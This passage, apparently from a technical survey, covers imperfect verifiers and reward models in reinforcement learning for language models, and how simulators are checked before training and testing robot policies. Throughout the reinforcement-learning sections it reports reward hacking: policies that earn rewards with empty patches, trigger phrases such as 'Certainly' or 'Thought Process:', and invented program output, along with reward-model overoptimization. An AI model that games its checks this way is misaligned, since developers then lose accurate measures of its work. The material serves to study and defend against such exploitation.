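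*CodeMidas* (2026) relies on execution as the only source of reward. It generates tests for each task, checks that they give consistent results and judge solutions properly, and uses adversarial agents to look for leaked answers. A formal proof goes further than tests because it covers every possible input. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), the reward is based on the share of the necessary proof steps that a program completes. Training raised the share of programs that the proof checker accepted from 66.1% to 93.5% on one benchmark and from 56.3% to 100% on another. This reward also worked better than a pass-or-fail one. But a proof only shows that a program meets its specification, which can be incomplete or too narrow, just like a set of tests.

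### Rules and models in mathematics

A verifier for mathematical answers only has to compare each answer with a known one, and most developers use hand-written rules for this. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) found that more than 99% of the answers these rules accept are correct. But the rules also reject about 14% of correct answers on average, because they treat some equivalent answers, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes", as different. This share rises as models improve, because stronger models solve problems with more complicated answers.

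To fix this, the team built a hybrid in which rules check every answer and a small language model rechecks the ones they reject. A policy trained with the hybrid averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for rules alone, but training took about 26% longer.

They then fine-tuned the small model to be a better verifier. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and more of the answers it accepted were correct. Yet after about 450 rounds of training with this verifier, the reward rose sharply while the policy's real accuracy fell. The policy had learned to produce answers with no mathematical content, which the verifier accepted. The policy's best version scored 55.6%, hardly better than with rules alone.

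In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers on answers that are harder to compare, such as matrices and piecewise functions. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with three verifiers on two sets of problems. The table shows the model's average score across mathematics and science benchmarks, which was 13.3 before training.

| Verifier | Mostly numerical answers | Complex answers |
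|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| Fine-tuned model, 1.5 billion parameters | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a large general-purpose model | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of verifier hardly mattered for numerical answers, but only the large model worked well for complex ones. With those answers, the small verifier left the policy worse than before training, even though it had agreed with human judges on 82.7% of a set of difficult comparisons. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do serious damage. A likely cause is that the policy exploited the verifier. Huang and colleagues had found that the same verifier, one of the most accurate they compared, accepted up to 28.5% of the answers in some groups they had designed to fool it.

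The two mathematics studies and SWE-World suggest different answers to whether a verifier should write out its reasoning. Reasoning prevented the collapse in SWE-World, but Huang and colleagues found that verifiers that reasoned in writing were easier to fool than those trained to give a direct verdict. A policy trained with a direct verifier showed no sign of exploiting it. The difficulty of the judgement may explain the difference. Working out whether a patch will pass dozens of tests takes many more steps than comparing two short answers, and a misleading answer can steer the reasoning. Written reasoning isn't always necessary even for code, since SWE-RM outputs a single word and still worked as a reward after training on 100,000 rollouts.

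## How much error in the reward can training survive?

SWE-World's agents improved although their reward model accepted about a quarter of the failing patches. Training with a weaker reward model collapsed after about 20 steps. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, propose a threshold that might separate such cases. It depends on a single number:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

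J is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. One theory predicts that the policy improves if J is above zero, stalls at zero and gets worse below it. Under this theory, a verifier that accepts 90% of wrong answers could still improve a policy, as long as it accepts more than 90% of correct ones.

### Why the sign of J matters

Suppose the policy answers a task wrongly with probability p. GRPO gives each answer in a group an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. A correct answer earns an average reward equal to the true-positive rate, and a wrong one earns the false-positive rate. Subtracting the group's average from both leaves the difference between them unchanged, so

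average advantage of a correct answer − average advantage of a wrong one = J/σ

The next step is to work out how far this gap moves the policy. Let a single adjustable number z set the probability of a wrong answer, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A policy-gradient algorithm changes z in proportion to the average of the advantage times the slope of the log-probability of the answer given. That slope is 1 − p for a wrong answer and −p for a correct one. Wrong answers occur with probability p and correct ones with probability 1 − p, so the average change in z is proportional to

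p(1 − p)A_wrong − (1 − p)pA_correct = −p(1 − p)J/σ

A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. With a learning rate η, this gives

dp/dt = −η[p(1 − p)]² J/σ

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides whether wrong answers become rarer or more common.

With a perfect verifier, J is 1 and σ is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the noisy speed by the perfect one gives

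relative speed = J√(p(1 − p))/σ

When about half the answers are wrong and the verifier accepts about half of all answers, both standard deviations are close to 0.5 and the relative speed is J.

### A test on coding problems

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program the model wrote with real tests, then flipped some verdicts at random. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model solved 12.8%.

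| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results change direction where the theory predicts. The fall at −0.1 is surprisingly steep, and the team suspects that the limit on answer length caused part of it. The model may have written longer answers as it got worse, and the software gave no reward to any answer over the limit, which would have lowered J further.

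The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ because σ also matters. When 87% of answers are wrong, a verifier that accepts many of them gives so many undeserved rewards that the few deserved ones are hard to distinguish. By the formula, a model should at first learn more than twice as fast with the verifier that makes only false rejections.

The paper's title refers to its stronger claim, that a positive J affects only the rate of learning, not the final result. The experiment doesn't settle this, because every run stopped after 1,410 updates, when the noisy runs were still behind.

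The theory also rests on several assumptions:

- *The policy already gives some correct answers.* If p is 1, the formula gives no change at all, however good the verifier. If one answer in a thousand is correct, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain anything to reinforce.
- *Nothing holds the policy back.* Many developers penalise a policy for drifting from its starting point. With such a penalty, p settles somewhere between zero and its starting value, and a lower J leaves it higher.
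- *The errors are random.* Every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance, so the policy can't learn which mistakes pay.

### Two reward models from SWE-World

J can be calculated for the 32-billion-parameter reward model that Sun and colleagues used in training. The model had an accuracy of 0.754, a precision of 0.779 (the share of accepted patches that were correct) and a recall, or true-positive rate, of 0.770.

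If c is the share of test rollouts that were correct, the model rightly accepted 0.770c of all rollouts and wrongly rejected 0.230c. Since 22.1% of the patches it accepted were wrong, it wrongly accepted another 0.770c × 0.221/0.779 = 0.218c. The two kinds of error add up to 0.246, so 0.448c = 0.246 and c is about 0.55. The false-positive rate is then 0.218 × 0.55/0.45, or about 0.27, and J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, is 0.77 − 0.27 = 0.50.

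The theory therefore predicts that an agent learns about half as fast with simulated tests as with real ones on tasks it solves half the time. On harder tasks, the predicted speed falls to about a third of the speed with real tests when 10% of attempts are correct, and a ninth when 1% are. Simulated tests have to be much cheaper than real ones to make up for the slower learning.

The same calculation works for the version that did not write out its reasoning, which had an accuracy of 0.578. If we again assume that 55% of the rollouts were correct, and take a recall of 0.704, the model accepted about 58% of wrong patches and J was about 0.13. The recall hardly matters, because any possible value leaves J between 0.06 and 0.23. The assumed share of correct rollouts matters more, but it would have to be about 69% for J to fall to zero.

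If the collapsed run used a model like this one, the theory predicts that it would improve slowly, at perhaps an eighth of the clean speed. Instead, the policy learned to submit short, invalid patches. Random errors at the same rate should not have caused that, so the damage must have come from errors the policy could seek out.

An average can hide such errors. Suppose a verifier accepts 70% of correct patches, 57% of ordinary wrong ones and 95% of empty ones. At first only 1% of patches are empty, so J is 0.12. In a simplified version of the model above, the share of each kind of patch grows exponentially at a rate set by its acceptance rate, and the shares are then rescaled to total 100%.

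| Training time (arbitrary units) | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 44% | 1% |
| 8 | 71% | 20% | 9% |
| 16 | 48% | 5% | 47% |
| 24 | 12% | 0.4% | 88% |

The policy improves at first, as J predicts, because correct patches replace ordinary wrong ones. Meanwhile, the empty patches spread and eventually replace everything else. J turns negative along the way, but a developer who measured it only at the start would have no warning.

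### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors under controlled conditions. They trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and corrupted an exact check of the answers in different ways. With the uncorrupted check, the success rate rose from about 20% to 90%.

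Moderate rates of random error only delayed learning. When the verifier rejected half of the correct answers at random, one of the two models also finished with a lower success rate. Systematic rejections mostly caused only a delay. In the most extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, the other got past the language detector by repeating English words, and both then learned arithmetic.

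Systematically accepting wrong answers did lasting harm. When the verifier accepted any answer close to the right one, nearly every attempt earned a reward by about step 50, so the models had nothing left to learn from and stopped improving. In another test, the verifier accepted any answer containing a particular word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports final success rates of 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% when the verifier made no errors.

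The words had different effects because of the habits that came with them. A model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly, but to use the word "python", the models wrote a short program and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measured this by averaging the advantage that answers containing a given phrase would have earned from the exact check. Phrases that were common before training and went with wrong answers led to collapse, while common phrases that went with correct answers led to a plateau. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers usually died out, partly because this verifier never rejected a correct answer, so a trick could earn at most the same reward as a correct answer. In the invented example above, by contrast, the empty patches spread because the verifier accepted them more often than correct ones.

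A verifier that makes fewer errors can even produce worse policies. The team changed the verifier that accepted near misses so that it accepted only those on one side of the right answer. It made fewer mistakes, but the policies trained with it were worse, apparently because the rewards pushed them towards consistently guessing too high or too low.

The researchers planted these errors, but natural ones can behave the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to accept answers opening with a phrase that suggests reasoning. After training against it, 94% of the policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. By contrast, weak programming tests raised the training reward by 8 points without affecting performance on other problems, and the wrong programs they accepted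 did not become more common over 800 steps. Evidently, the policy had not learned to produce such programs systematically.

### Random errors can cost more than time

Some researchers dispute that random errors only slow learning. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) includes a proof that noisy rewards lead to a strictly worse policy, and in its experiments randomly flipping rewards lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending largely on the model. Gupta and Joshi trace much of the disagreement to differences in training. The *Noise-corrected GRPO* experiments had a fixed length and a penalty for drift, and Rad and colleagues' theory also predicts a permanent loss with such a penalty. The experiments also left out the usual limit on the size of each update, and restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

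How the errors are grouped matters too. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. In one version, they flipped the test results for every attempt in some groups. Flipping up to 20% of the groups lowered the final score by less than a percentage point, and flipping 30% lowered it by about two, though the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

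In another version, they flipped the results of individual attempts. At a rate of 10%, the final score was 0.863, compared with 0.883 for whole-group flips and 0.884 without errors. Normalization probably explains the difference. If all eight attempts in a group are wrong and the verifier flips every verdict, the attempts still have equal rewards, so the policy learns nothing from them. If it flips just one, that attempt's reward is 2.6 standard deviations above the group average, which pushes the policy strongly toward a wrong answer. However, the 0.863 score comes from only two training runs.

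*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studied mistakes in the answer key, some of which were a language model's own errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, replacing 10% of the correct answers with the model's errors lowered the average score across five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. A wrong answer key rewards the same mistake every time the question comes up, and here the model was already inclined to make that mistake.

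Two results in the survey don't fit the J theory, one worse than it predicts and the other better. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of verdicts were flipped, although J was still 0.4, while a Qwen model under similar conditions lost only about 4 points at 40%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark from random rewards, where J is zero and the theory predicts no gain, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about why. The model's earlier training data may have included the benchmark, or training on random rewards may have strengthened behaviors that already worked. Other model families gained little from random rewards or got worse. Since 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model, any general figure for how much noise training can tolerate is doubtful.

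### Overoptimization

A policy can exploit a reward model's mistakes in the same way when the model gives scores on a scale and so has no true or false positives. The policy's score keeps rising while the quality of its answers levels off and then falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so the team used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to compare pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised policies against those smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

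They measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

- choosing the best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β the damage from exploiting errors. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the peak would come at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing from many more would give worse answers, even though the reward model would score them higher.

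Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could go further before quality fell. More training data also helped, but reward models with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The first curve, fitted to choices among up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later found, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), that the second curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on people's preferences. Leaving out the separate reward model therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

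Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the developer allows, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

√(min(K, log M))

The logarithm appears because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. Even a perfect reader of the data can only pick the best answer it has evidence about, and the expected quality of the best of n random draws from a bell curve grows roughly as √(log n). In this simple form, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the best achievable expected quality by only about 40%. The allowed drift should also grow with log M, because a tighter limit would waste data and a looser one would let the policy exploit more of the reward's errors.

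In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the rule explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best scores with data size. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the relationship is less certain than the diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues tested selecting and reweighting existing answers, but have not yet tested reinforcement learning or human judgements.

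### Stopping early and limiting drift

The curves suggest stopping training when quality peaks. The reward keeps rising after that point, so finding the peak requires frequent, independent measurements of quality. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a system that ends a training job when its evaluation scores deteriorate. The system saved 24% of the planned computation when evaluations ran after every 5% of training, but less than 1% when they ran after every 30%, because it detected the decline too late.

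Exploitation also starts at different points in different runs. *SimHack* (2026) draws on 325 training runs on programming problems and finds that the onset depends on the training recipe and chance as well as the model's initial tendency to cheat. It also presents a lightweight simulator of the training process, which predicted the onset for a new recipe better than five real runs of that recipe did. Using the simulator to order the problems and identify the riskiest ones delayed exploitation by 96.6% in real runs. Ordering problems from easy to hard made exploitation worse, as did generating more attempts per problem.

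Instead of stopping training early, a developer can penalise the policy for diverging from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that this did no better. The penalty made the policy settle sooner, but at any given divergence the gold score was the same as without it. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Random errors delay learning, but a penalty can make the loss permanent by keeping the policy from the correct answers that longer training would have reached. A penalty makes most sense when the developer suspects exploitable errors, and a low limit on drift is hard to justify for a verifier whose mistakes have no pattern.

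### Refreshing the reward model

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the answers it learned from. Developers can collect new judgements on the policy's current answers and retrain it. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If a policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, its final score rises by

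βd log k

By this formula, the second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried this for four rounds, again with a large reward model in place of people. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, and for most methods the gains shrank after the third, much as the formula suggests. A small amount remained after the fourth round with every method they tried. Training each new reward model on the judgements from all rounds so far worked far better than using only the latest judgements or a sample of constant size, presumably because the old data keeps the reward model rejecting exploits it learned to reject in earlier rounds.

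The policy's starting point also mattered. Restarting from the original policy in every round was reliable but discarded earlier progress. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from bad behavior they had learned early. The policy in these experiments had only 410 million parameters, so it may have been worse at finding exploits than a current model.

The same approach works on judges that give a yes or no. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers searched for short strings of text that fooled a judge, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. This prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But a new search found other strings, which the fine-tuned judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

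### Checking a sample accurately

A developer with a slow but accurate verifier can use it for some of the work and a fast one for the rest. Egashira and colleagues tested this by switching to the exact check at regular intervals. Where training had plateaued without the exact check, using it in one step out of ten was enough to reduce the plateau to a delay. Where training had collapsed, using it in one step out of ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing the collapse required using it in every second step.

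In most of these runs, the policy still learned the trick and combined it with correct work. Once every answer contained the trigger, the faulty verifier accepted them all. Its high false-positive rate was harmless in this case because its reward no longer differed between answers, so the policy learned only from the exact check.

Researchers can also use accurate checks only where they help most. In another method from Gupta and Joshi's survey, simple rules check every answer and a small model rechecks about 10% of the rejected ones. This gives a running estimate of how often the rules reject correct answers, which the training algorithm uses to correct its updates. When the rules rejected correct answers in a particular format, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With the natural errors of an ordinary rule-based verifier, it added only 1.2 to 2.8 points. It failed on wrong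 answer keys of the kind Zhu and Kang studied, even when researchers gave the method the true error rates. Nobody has tested it against errors that a policy can exploit. In a different setting, where a model's own majority vote served as the answer key, supplying correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random.

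Finding a trick takes fewer checks than correcting for one. If 5% of the accepted answers rely on it, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1% do, the sample has to be about 300 for the same chance. With 100 correct and 100 wrong rollouts, the margin of error on J for SWE-World's two reward models would be about 0.12 or 0.13, which is small enough to show that a J of 0.50 is positive, but barely small enough for a J of 0.13. The sample also has to come from the current policy, since the invalid patches that ruined SWE-World's weaker run only became common after training had begun.

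## Is a simulator that is good enough for training good enough for testing?

A simulator that is good enough for training is not always good enough for testing. The RoboCup team trained a better goal-scoring policy in its detailed simulator than in its crude one, but tests in the detailed simulator didn't reveal the difference. The opposite also happens. Two early versions of SWE-RM were equally good at selecting patches, but only one was fit for training.

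A simulator is good enough for training if it rewards the best behaviour more than the alternatives. Suppose simulated cups break under a firm grip that a real cup would survive. A policy trained there learns to hold cups gently, which also works in a real kitchen. But as a test, the same simulator would fail a policy that grips firmly and never breaks a real cup. A test has to give accurate results for every policy that developers run in it, including mediocre ones.

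In other ways testing is less demanding. A test may need hundreds of rollouts where reinforcement learning needs millions, so the simulator can be much slower. A policy trained elsewhere also hasn't been optimized to exploit the simulator's errors. That advantage disappears if developers keep adjusting the policy until it passes, because they are then selecting for policies that exploit those errors, much as training does.

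How accurate a test must be depends on the decision it informs. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a study of learned simulators for testing robots, says they should preserve the ranking of policies, their success and their risks. To choose between two policies, a developer only needs the right order, so a simulator that takes 20 points off every score does no harm. To decide whether a policy is ready for use, the developer needs its actual success rate.

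Safety tests are the hardest because they have to show how often rare failures occur. If a policy never fails in n independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence), so ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. A fast simulator can complete that many runs, but if it misses half of all failures, the true rate could be twice that limit. More runs also won't reveal a failure that the simulator can't represent.

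### Measuring agreement

To check a simulator, researchers run the same policies in simulation and on the real system, then compare the success rates. Most report the Pearson correlation. If s_i and r_i are the simulated and real success rates of policy i, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all policies, it is

sum of (s_i − s̄)(r_i − r̄) / √[sum of (s_i − s̄)² × sum of (r_i − r̄)²]

A Pearson correlation of 1 means the real success rates rise in a perfect straight line with the simulated ones, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation using each policy's rank instead of its success rate.

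*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) describes weaknesses in both the Pearson and Spearman correlations. The Pearson correlation drops when the relationship between simulated and real performance is curved, even if the policies are ranked perfectly, and it can change greatly by chance when all the policies are about equally good. The Spearman correlation penalizes swapping two nearly equal policies as much as swapping a good one with a bad one.

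They propose a measure called mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, which takes the cost of each mistake into account:

1. For every pair of policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order, take the difference between their real success rates.
2. For each policy, keep the largest of these differences, or zero if it has none.
3. Average the results over all policies.

Zero is a perfect ranking. An invented example shows why the choice of measure matters:

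| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 75% |
| B | 80% | 85% |
| C | 50% | 50% |
| D | 30% | 30% |
| E | 10% | 10% |

The Pearson correlation is 0.975 and the Spearman correlation is 0.9, but the simulator ranks the top two policies in the wrong order. A developer who picks the winner in simulation gets B and loses 10 percentage points in real success rate. The correlation is high mainly because the simulator separates A and B from three policies that nobody would choose. The MMRV is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.04. If B's real success rate were 60%, the Spearman correlation would still be 0.9, but the developer would lose 30 points and the MMRV would rise to 0.12.

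The real measurements are uncertain too. With 20 real trials per policy, the standard error of the difference between A and B is about 11 points, more than the difference itself. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 200 trials of each policy. When a study reports a small ranking error, the real trials may have ranked the policies incorrectly.

### Robots that slide along walls

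Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) argued in *Sim2Real Predictivity* that a simulator should be judged by how well it predicts real results, not by how realistic it looks. They put cardboard obstacles in a room, scanned it in 3D and loaded the scan into the Habitat simulator. They then tested nine navigation policies on the same routes in the real room and the simulated one. The real tests took 40.5 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

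The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18 with the settings of a 2019 public contest. Nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, while the real success rates varied widely. One cause was that the simulated robot slid along any wall it hit. The policies had learned to cut corners this way, but the real robot stopped when it touched a wall. The correlation for path efficiency was higher, at 0.603, but the simulator still put 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

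The team then ran the test with and without sliding, and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting, with no sliding and no random error, raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for path efficiency, and left only five pairs in the wrong order. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because the team chose the setting using the same nine policies. With so few policies, the 95% confidence interval for the success correlation is also wide, from about 0.4 to 0.97.

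The random movement errors helped in training but hurt in testing. Policies trained with the full amount did better on the real robot than those trained with half as much, for all three kinds of visual input. With a depth camera, for instance, path efficiency was 0.74 compared with 0.59. Yet the simulated test predicted real results best with no random error. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their model of the errors didn't match the real robot. Inaccurate noise can still be useful in training, even though it makes test scores less accurate.

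### Realistic enough for picking up a can

Robots that handle objects are harder to simulate than robots that only avoid them. Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes that copy the test set-ups of two real robot arms. The policies tested in these scenes had learned from real recordings, so they had never practised in the simulator.

The team adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated arm until recorded commands moved it much as they had moved the real one, without trying to copy every physical detail. They put photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm. The table shows how well different methods compared six policies, averaged over three kinds of task.

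| Method | MMRV | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER, matched to the real scene | 0.056 | 0.924 |
| SIMPLER, averaged over varied scenes | 0.143 | 0.778 |
| Error in predicting recorded actions | 0.375 | 0.308 |

The second method applies domain randomization to a test, and it was clearly worse than matching the real scene. A policy can adapt to varied scenes during training but not during a test, where unfamiliar scenes lower some policies' scores more than others'. One policy, Octo-Base, never succeeded when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the corrected versions. It was also sensitive to the real arm's appearance. When the team covered that arm in gift wrap, Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than that of a policy that had been less sensitive in simulation.

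Partial improvements in realism could make the test worse. For opening and closing drawers, the MMRV was 0.087 with no visual corrections. It rose to 0.142 when the team corrected the background and the drawer but not the arm, and fell to 0.050 when they corrected all three. The team suspects that policies do badly when parts of a scene don't match. Physical details mattered less. Changing the weight of a can or the friction in a drawer shifted success rates by up to 15%, but the simulated and real results still agreed well.

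One SIMPLER scene ran about seven times as fast as a real trial. That would be very slow for reinforcement learning, but it's useful for a test that needs only a few hundred attempts.

### Newer policies, weaker agreement

A simulator that ranked the policies of 2024 correctly may not rank later ones correctly. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five recent policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The policies attempted nine tabletop tasks on a real arm and matching tasks in three simulators, with changes to the scene's appearance or layout, the wording of the instructions, or the objects. The table shows the average agreement between the simulated and real results.

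| Simulator | Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

SIMPLER did much worse than in the original study, possibly in part because its scenes replicate the setups of two other robots. But *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compared SIMPLER's scores for five policies with published real-robot results and found an MMRV of 0.064, close to the original figure. The Kendall correlation, which is the share of policy pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order, was 0.60. With ten pairs and no ties, eight were in the right order and two in the wrong order.

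Matching the simulator to the particular robot can make simulated results much better at predicting real performance. In *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), results on a general benchmark correlated at −0.475 with real performance on four tasks, while results from simulations designed to resemble the real set-ups correlated at 0.895.

All of these comparisons involve few policies. Five policies can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of those rankings have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.7 with the true one, so a random ranking would do that well about 12% of the time. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 combinations of method and task instead of calculating correlations from only four methods per task. But pooling can also make a simulator look better than it is. If some tasks are much harder than others, a simulator that reproduces only that difference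 will have a high correlation without ranking the methods correctly.

The simulators in *A Practical Recipe* were less useful for choosing the best policy than their correlations suggest. One policy, π0.5, was the best on the real arm under three of the four kinds of change. REALM and VLA-Arena each ranked it first under all four, so each was right in three of the four cases. A developer who always chose π0.5 without running a simulation would have done equally well.

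The same study found that a little training in the simulator can make it a better test. Policies trained only on real images may fail in simulation because the simulator looks unfamiliar. After the team fine-tuned the policies on a little data from REALM, the average Spearman correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task gave the best results. After 20, the simulator was worse than before any fine-tuning at predicting which changes would cause trouble on the real robot. The researchers think the policies had begun to overfit to the simulated tasks and had become less sensitive to changes such as a reworded instruction.

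### Testing robots in generated video

A physics simulator needs a model of every object in the scene, which is a lot of work for a cluttered kitchen. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team used a video generator instead. They fine-tuned Veo 2, which normally makes videos from written descriptions, on recordings of robots. The fine-tuned model receives the current images from the robot's four cameras and a series of planned arm positions, and generates what the cameras would show next. The policy responds to those images with its next movements, and this repeats until the episode is eight seconds long. People then watch the video and decide whether the robot succeeded.

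The team checked the simulator against more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies on five tasks. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the policies accurately, and the simulated and real success rates had a strong linear correlation. But the simulated rates were lower than the real ones, so they can't show whether a particular policy is reliable enough to use.

The team also edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object to pick up, then recreated those scenes in the real world. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that toys would hurt performance least and unfamiliar objects most. Across the changes, the Pearson correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06. Policies were harder to tell apart with unfamiliar objects because all of them did badly.

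The simulator can also show dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk. In one, a robot told to quickly grab a block touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still inside. The team reproduced both failures on a physical robot with props, so the weaknesses were real. These tests don't measure how common such failures are in ordinary use, because the team chose the scenes for their hazards.

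The simulator makes physical errors, especially when the robot touches small objects. In one video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. Consistent videos of a minute or more are a goal for future work. The team gives no speed for the system but says that more efficient video generation would make large-scale testing easier.

Good rankings also don't show that such a simulator is safe to train in. In *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), World Labs, a simulation technology company, argues that models built to produce plausible images can't be trusted to train a robot. For example, a robot trained with reinforcement learning could learn to exploit objects that the model invented.

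### Imagined successes

Veo made policies look worse than they were, but many other learned simulators make them look better. A video model trained mostly on successful demonstrations may show a robot lifting an object that its gripper has missed. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports that two such models overestimated success most for the weakest policies, which made the differences between policies look smaller.

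*DreamTrue* (2026) measured this effect with 240 sequences of robot actions. The scores from an existing model roughly followed the line

simulated success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087

A policy that truly succeeds 10% of the time would score about 18%, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would score about 91%. The study's own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Both studies measured error against a physics simulator, so the errors relative to a real robot could be larger.

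Adding failures to the training data helps a simulator's scores match real results. *ProWorld* (2026) included failed attempts from a detailed physics simulator, and its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with real success rates across three policies and four tasks. *PlayWorld* (2026) learned from a robot playing with objects on its own and reached a correlation of 0.88. *Physical Canvas* (2026), whose model also predicts touch, raised its average correlation with real results from 0.60 to 0.89 by also training the model on the state of the scene.

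*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest figures, with a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 for six policies on 90 sessions each. But this was an easier test, because the model received each policy's whole sequence of actions at the start. Those actions seem to have come from real sessions. If so, they may reveal the result. For example, a robot that reaches for the same object twice probably missed it the first time. The method would also be of little use for a new policy, since someone would have to run that policy on a real robot first.

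Imagined successes are particularly harmful in a safety test because they hide the failures the test is supposed to count. A model could rank ten policies perfectly and still show half of their dangerous mistakes as successes.

### One simulator for both jobs

*Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) presents 3D World Simulator, a learned simulator for both training and testing. It predicts how a three-dimensional scene changes, then draws that scene from any camera position, so the views agree with one another. This is difficult for a model that generates each image separately. The simulator can also predict what touch sensors on a robot's fingertips would register.

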